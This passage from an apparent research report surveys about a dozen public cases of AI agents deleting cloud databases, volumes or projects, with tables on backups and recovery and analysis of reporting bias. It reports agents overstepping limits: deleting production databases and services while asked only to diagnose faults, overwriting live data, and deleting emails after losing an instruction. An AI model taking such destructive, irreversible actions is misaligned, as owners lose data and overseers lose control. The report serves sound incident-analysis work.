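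*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public evidence on recovery features in 50 agent systems. Twelve are research projects with no reports of recovery in real use. For the other 38, the study found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature on real work, counting each combination of tool and feature once. Nineteen reports describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other ten are unclear.

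Rollback fully recovered the work in only one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in one of 27. Some rollbacks caused further losses. A user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes, much like the whole-file restores in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment. Kilo Code's revert feature undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

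These numbers don't measure how often the features fail. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users came from GitHub's issue trackers, where people report problems and have little reason to post about an undo that worked. AI models also did the first round of labeling on the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

The comparison between features is more informative, since the same bias affects all of them to some degree. Session logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves. None of the 38 tools could reverse changes an agent had made in outside systems. After a cloud deletion, the operator should therefore export the session log before pressing undo, which may also rewind the conversation that contains the log.

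## What the reported incidents show about protection and loss

At least eleven public reports since 2025 describe an AI agent deleting a database, a disk or a whole project in the cloud. Four are the well-known cases of DataTalks.Club, PocketOS, the Supabase reset and Lemkin's app on Replit. In the other seven, a user posted about the loss, usually to ask for help, and several of those threads end before the outcome is clear.

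A case counts if the owner or the provider blamed an agent, and if a named cloud service hosted the affected resource for an application. This rule excludes personal email and synced folders, which agents have also deleted.

### Databases without a usable backup

On October 15, 2025, a customer lost all the data in a Postgres database on Railway after the code editor Cursor ran a migration automatically. In *URGENT*, delfinaspais-cl (2025) asked Railway for any copy from before 02:20 UTC, because the dashboard listed only manual backups made after the deletion, when the database was already empty. Railway replied that without an earlier backup the data was gone.

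Another Railway customer lost a database with live users in 2025 while working in Claude Code. In *Data Recovery Postgres*, runrevr wrote that the agent "did something that cleaned out my entire database". There was no backup, and Railway said it couldn't restore data lost through a user's actions.

The same customer, runrevr, then opened a second thread, *My Postgres Data Disappeared*, asking whether a system failure could have caused the loss. Railway replied that Claude Code had deleted the data, as the first thread had disclosed, and that it wouldn't answer further threads about it. Neither thread includes the command or a log, so the claim that Claude Code deleted the data rests on what the customer believed at the time. Both threads describe the same loss, so a count of threads rather than incidents would include it twice.

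Around July 2026, a third customer asked an agent to install LiteLLM, a program that gives applications one connection to many language models. The agent created a new database for it but entered the production database's address in LiteLLM's settings. This overwrote the production data, as denseflux explains in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*. The Supabase reset happened in much the same way, when an agent gave a tool the address of the live database instead of a disposable one.

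The customer had no backup and believed that Railway's cheaper Hobby plan didn't allow any. Railway's support bot declined to restore the data and recommended switching on volume backups. The customer was left with many hours, possibly days, of retyping the records.

### Deleted services, disks and projects

Railway has a built-in agent that customers can ask to diagnose a fault. Two customers reported that the agent deleted their database service while trying to fix a fault.

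The thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* describes an incident from around March 2026. A customer, johanstivenrengifo, asked the agent to analyze a connection error. The agent deleted Postgres and the attached disk, then set up a new service with an empty disk. The old disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. The customer marked the thread as solved before anyone replied, perhaps after finding the restore link in their email or after giving up.

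Around June 2026, an agent deleted and recreated the second customer's service but left the 5 GB volume in place, according to jeffreymachlin in the thread *Major postgres issue stemming from outage and agent mess ups*. The new service had no login details configured, so nobody could get into the database. The customer asked for new credentials or an export of the data, and the thread has no replies.

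PocketOS lost its volume in a similar way, while an agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch. Deleting a component and creating a new one is a reasonable way to repair a web server that stores nothing, but not a database. An agent that only has to find a fault can do most of that work with read access to logs and settings.

In the largest of the smaller cases, Claude Code deleted a Railway project and its databases on April 10, 2026, two weeks before the PocketOS deletion. About half an hour later, the customer asked in *My claude code deleted the whole project* (thwu1, 2026) whether the project could be recovered. Other users pointed to Railway's emailed restore link and the dashboard's list of deleted projects, but the customer found neither. One helper believed that volume backups are deleted along with the service, and the thread closed without a recovery.

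The email may be missing because the deletion went through Railway's API, which a coding agent could well have used and which had no grace period for deletions until later that month. The activity log didn't help, since it attributed the deletion to "Railway System". A helper who tested this found that the log seemed to attribute every removal that way, whoever had requested it.

### The eleven cases side by side

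The first table lists which protections were on. "Off" also covers services that don't offer the mechanism, and a dash means the mechanism doesn't apply to that kind of deletion. "On" under snapshots means there was at least one copy made before the damage. Object versioning has no column because none of the eleven reports mentions a storage bucket.

| Case | Date | Agent | What it deleted | Snapshots | Point-in-time recovery | Soft delete | Deletion protection |
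|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, on Replit | July 2025 | Replit's agent | Contents of a live database | Unknown | On | – | – |
| Claude Code wipe, on Railway | 2025 | Claude Code | Contents of a database | Off | Off | – | – |
| Cursor migration, on Railway | October 15, 2025 | Cursor | Contents of a database | Off | Off | – | – |
| DataTalks.Club, on AWS | February 26, 2026 | Claude Code | Database, network and servers | On | On | Off | Off |
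| Connection error, on Railway | About March 2026 | Railway's agent | Database service and its disk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deleted project, on Railway | April 10, 2026 | Claude Code | Project with all its databases | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS, on Railway | April 24, 2026 | Cursor | Database volume | On | Unknown | Off | Off |
| Missing login, on Railway | About June 2026 | Railway's agent | Database service, but not its disk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
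| LiteLLM setup, on Railway | About July 2026 | Not named | Contents of a database | Off | Off | – | – |
| Supabase reset | July 28, 2026 | Claude Code | Contents of 22 tables | On | Unknown | – | – |
| Antigravity, on Supabase | Not stated | Google's Antigravity | Contents of a database | Unknown | Unknown | – | – |

Some of these entries are inferences. Nobody at DataTalks.Club mentioned point-in-time recovery, for example, but RDS includes it whenever nightly automated backups are on.

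The second table shows what happened to the data.

| Case | Did a copy survive? | Who restored the data | How long it took | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Yes | The customer, with Replit's rollback | About a day | Unclear; at most the changes made after the checkpoint |
| Claude Code wipe | There was none | Nobody | – | The whole database |
| Cursor migration | There was none from before the damage | Nobody | – | The whole database |
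| DataTalks.Club | One, visible only to AWS | AWS | About 24 hours | Unclear; at most 21 hours of submissions |
| Connection error | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deleted project | Unknown | Nobody by the end of the thread | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS | One held by Railway, and a backup three months old | Railway | About two days | Nothing reported |
| Missing login | Yes, the disk itself | Nobody by the end of the thread | Unknown | Nothing at the time of the report |
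| LiteLLM setup | There was none | Nobody; the customer faced re-entering it | Many hours or days, by the customer's estimate | Whatever the customer couldn't re-enter |
| Supabase reset | Yes, for part of the data | The developer | Not stated | Unclear; most content came back or was rebuilt |
| Antigravity | Unknown | The user, by hand | Not stated | Unclear |

### What the columns add up to

Four owners had at least one kind of backup turned on, three had none, and it is unknown whether the other four had any. The first four (SaaStr, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and the developer in the Supabase reset) got most of their data back, although the Supabase developer had to rebuild some of it. None of the three owners without a backup recovered anything from a copy.

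In two of the four successful recoveries, at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the customers had recent backups but could no longer see them once the agent deleted the server or volume, so they had to wait for the provider. In the other two, at SaaStr and in the Supabase reset, the agent destroyed only the database's contents, so the owner still had a working service and could start restoring without anyone's permission.

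Soft delete and deletion protection could have applied in five cases. Each was off in two of them, and its status is unknown in the other three. These cases provide little evidence about how well the protections work, because a refused deletion doesn't produce an incident.

The outcomes fall into four groups:

- **Temporary loss (three cases).** SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their data back within about two days. SaaStr and DataTalks.Club may have lost some recent changes.
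- **Rebuilding by hand (three cases).** The owners in the Supabase reset, the Antigravity case and the LiteLLM case had to re-enter or recreate at least part of the data. Anything that existed only in the database may be gone.
- **Permanent loss (two cases).** In the Cursor migration and the Claude Code wipe, Railway told the owner that nothing was recoverable. It remains possible that either owner later found a copy elsewhere.
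- **Unknown (three cases).** The threads on the connection error, the deleted project and the missing login don't say how things ended. In the last of these, the data was still on the disk.

These groups describe only what happened to the data and don't account for the work involved. PocketOS is in the first group, but its founder still spent a Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings.

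Railway's help depended on what the agent had deleted. It recovered a deleted volume for PocketOS but recovered nothing for the three customers whose databases an agent had emptied or overwritten. A reply to docrocket-mad, who lost production tables to a SQL command, defends this difference. According to the reply, Railway keeps a snapshot as a safeguard when a volume is deleted, because that is an event in its own infrastructure, but a SQL statement is a valid operation in a service working as intended.

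That may well be Railway's policy, but a copy may still have existed. If Railway copies every customer's disk in case of disaster, a copy made before the SQL command would contain the missing tables. The customer stopped pressing Railway and tried to rebuild the data from the database's log, using a snapshot of the disk taken before any restart. They also told Railway that its published account of the PocketOS recovery made its protection sound broader than it is.

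### Why this is a count and not a rate

The first table has 32 cells where a mechanism could apply, and 17 of them are marked "Unknown". For several incidents, one more sentence from the customer would have been enough to fill in all four cells.

The eleven reported incidents don't give a rate of permanent loss, because nobody has published how many agents hold cloud credentials, how many resources they delete by mistake, or how many of those deletions owners quickly reverse. Two of the eleven cases ended in permanent loss, but that doesn't mean an operator has a two-in-eleven chance of losing everything.

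Seven of the eleven cases happened on Railway, most likely because Railway handles many support requests on a public forum, where anyone can read them years later. AWS handles support cases privately, and the DataTalks.Club case is public because Grigorev wrote about it. A comparison of providers based on this table would mostly reflect how publicly they handle support requests.

The table is also incomplete. It has no case from Azure, Google Cloud or Firebase, and Neon appears only as the company behind Replit's databases. It doesn't draw systematically on the GitHub issue trackers for coding agents, or on the incidents OpenAI has published about its own agents. More cases probably exist on all of these platforms and in both of these sources.

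### Reports that don't belong in the table

The most widely repeated report concerns the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) passed on the newspaper's claim that hundreds of days of work were gone.

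*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that the show was deleted through human error, with no AI involved. Re-editing the season has pushed its premiere into 2027. TV4 commissioned the show, so it isn't an independent judge of the accident, and it hasn't published the investigation. Even if Aftonbladet was right, the case wouldn't qualify as a cloud incident, because Tom's Hardware describes only a "production server" and nothing indicates that it was in the cloud.

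A Railway customer's complaint shows how an owner can wrongly conclude that an agent destroyed data. After a Railway outage on May 19, 2026, siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that Railway's agent had swapped a volume holding 433 MiB of data for an empty one. About a week later, Railway confirmed that the data was still on the original volume. The outage had damaged the database's log, which kept the database from starting.

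That customer still had a long outage. Railway advised making a backup and then running a command to reset the log. The customer replied that the Hobby plan didn't allow the backup and that the command failed because it had to run under a different user. The thread ends there, with the site still down and the data probably intact.

In another case, Amazon disputes 2026 press reports that a 2025 AWS outage began when an AI coding tool deleted an environment to recreate it. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and denied that its coding agent Kiro had caused the outage. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, cite both versions. Both could be partly true, since an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it.

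Some of the wiped databases are not confirmed to have been hosted in the cloud. Madden links to a report of 87 dropped tables but doesn't say where the database ran or whether the data was recovered.

Personal files and email are a separate problem, although the data is often in the cloud. Apple's iCloud had moved one user's documents off the computer, leaving empty placeholder files. Anthropic's Cowork agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues recreated this accident with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, and each lost the files in all three attempts. An assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails after it lost the instruction to only suggest deletions.

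### What the larger collections can add

Several research groups have collected far more incidents, but their data says little about cloud recovery.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest careful catalog, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They gathered 602 candidates from incident databases, security advisories, court records, the press and other sources. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked every record. The registry includes Replit's deletion of the SaaStr database.

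Of the 487 records, 92 describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. The registry also has a field for what happened to any safeguard, but the sources lack this information for 390 records (80%). Kumar and colleagues left the field out of their statistics. They also found too little information to analyze whether the damage was reversible, and they couldn't determine the agent's level of tool access for any record.

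The paper warns against treating the registry as a measure of risk, and its figures shift with the mix of publishers. Among cases where a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the records from a single security research site, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Its authors work for a company that sells security products for agents and so has an interest in the subject, but the paper is open about the registry's limits.

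Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In 72 of them, an agent caused harm in real use, most often data loss (32 cases). Only ten of the 72 involved an attacker. They labeled each incident by cause and type of harm, but not by where the data was stored or whether anyone recovered it, so readers can't tell from the published totals how many incidents were cloud deletions.

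The paper also includes 108 offline tests built from 96 of the incidents. Twelve tests never reproduced the reported harm, and seven of those involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The public reports describe the command that did the damage but little of the session that led up to it, so an outside researcher has to guess the rest.

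The one collection with figures on recovery mostly covers files on people's own computers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub. Among the reports that gave enough information, recovery went as follows:

| Outcome | Share of reports with known recoverability |
|---|---|
| Total loss | 23% |
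| Partial loss | 17% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort, for example from a backup | 29% |
| Easy to recover, for example with Git | 31% |

By this count, 40% of incidents involved at least some permanent loss. The figure doesn't apply directly to cloud databases, because developers usually keep code in Git, which makes many deletions easy to reverse, while many databases have no such history. The 40% also includes leaked passwords and keys, which can't be undone but don't involve deletion. It excludes all reports with no information about how recovery went.

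Cyera's list, compiled by Halamish and Tokarev, contains 188 cases in which an agent caused damage without an attacker. Because the list comes from a vendor, it is better used to find individual cases than as a statistic. An operator would need to check each one against the owner's account, as the Swedish television story shows.

### How publicity, support tickets and silence distort the picture

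News coverage tends to exaggerate the loss, because reporters write while the data is missing and may not write again once it is recovered. Crane announced on April 27, 2026 that Railway had recovered the PocketOS data. The next day, Farrant (2026) published *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, a headline that doesn't mention the recovery.

Incident databases may never update early reports of data loss. The OECD's AI-generated summary of the DataTalks.Club case still lists 2.5 years of Grigorev's data as lost, while the AI Incident Database lists the same data as jeopardized and notes that AWS reportedly restored a snapshot. A count of permanent losses would therefore be one higher from the OECD's database than from the AI Incident Database. Errors in incident records are also common, and Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually for a number,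 a date or the name of a model.

But publicity can also make recovery look easier than it is. Most of the data was recovered in all four cases that had press coverage or a detailed account. In the seven cases known mainly from a user's post, no data was restored from a copy.

Public attention may explain part of the gap. Crane reached Railway's chief executive in public within ten minutes, and Railway's engineers eventually recovered the volume. Two weeks earlier, the customer whose project Claude Code had deleted got help only from other users, as far as the thread shows. The two deletions may have differed technically, and Railway may have helped the earlier customer in private, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity determines who gets their data back. Still, an operator shouldn't assume the PocketOS outcome is typical.

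Support forums exaggerate loss for another reason. People who can restore their own data rarely ask for help. Suppose agents wipe 1,000 databases in a year, and the owners of 900 have working backups. If 1% of those owners post about it, along with 30% of the owners without backups:

posts from owners with backups = 900 × 0.01 = 9

posts from owners without backups = 100 × 0.30 = 30

In this example, 10% of wiped databases were lost for good, but someone reading the forum would conclude that the figure was 77% (30 of 39).

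Conversely, a thread's status can make a loss look like a recovery. Railway's forum automatically marks inactive threads as solved, so the thread about the Cursor migration is marked "Solved" even though Railway had told the customer that the data was gone. An automated count of solved threads would include it as a success.

Both good and bad outcomes often go unreported. When a provider refuses a deletion, or an owner undoes one in a minute, there is usually nothing to publish. Kumar and colleagues note that successful safeguards are seldom reported, which makes every mechanism look less effective than it is. A company that permanently loses its customers' records may also have legal, contractual and reputational reasons not to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests how little companies volunteer. It covers 44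 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and only two came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that nobody disclosed.

Some public reports of deletions probably involve agents but don't mention them. In one report, bushmasterhtps told Railway that "a Prisma command was run" against the production database, which could mean that either a person or an agent ran it. A developer asking for an urgent restore has no particular reason to mention an agent, and may have a reason not to, since providers tend to refuse help after a customer's own mistake.

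We don't know how far these biases offset each other, and collecting more news stories or forum threads won't tell us. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident reporting relies largely on public information and so misses sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The details missing from reports of deletions are more ordinary, and an owner could fill most of the unknown cells by publishing the exact request and the interface it went through, the backup and protection settings at the time, who restored the data and when, and the time of the newest recovered record.
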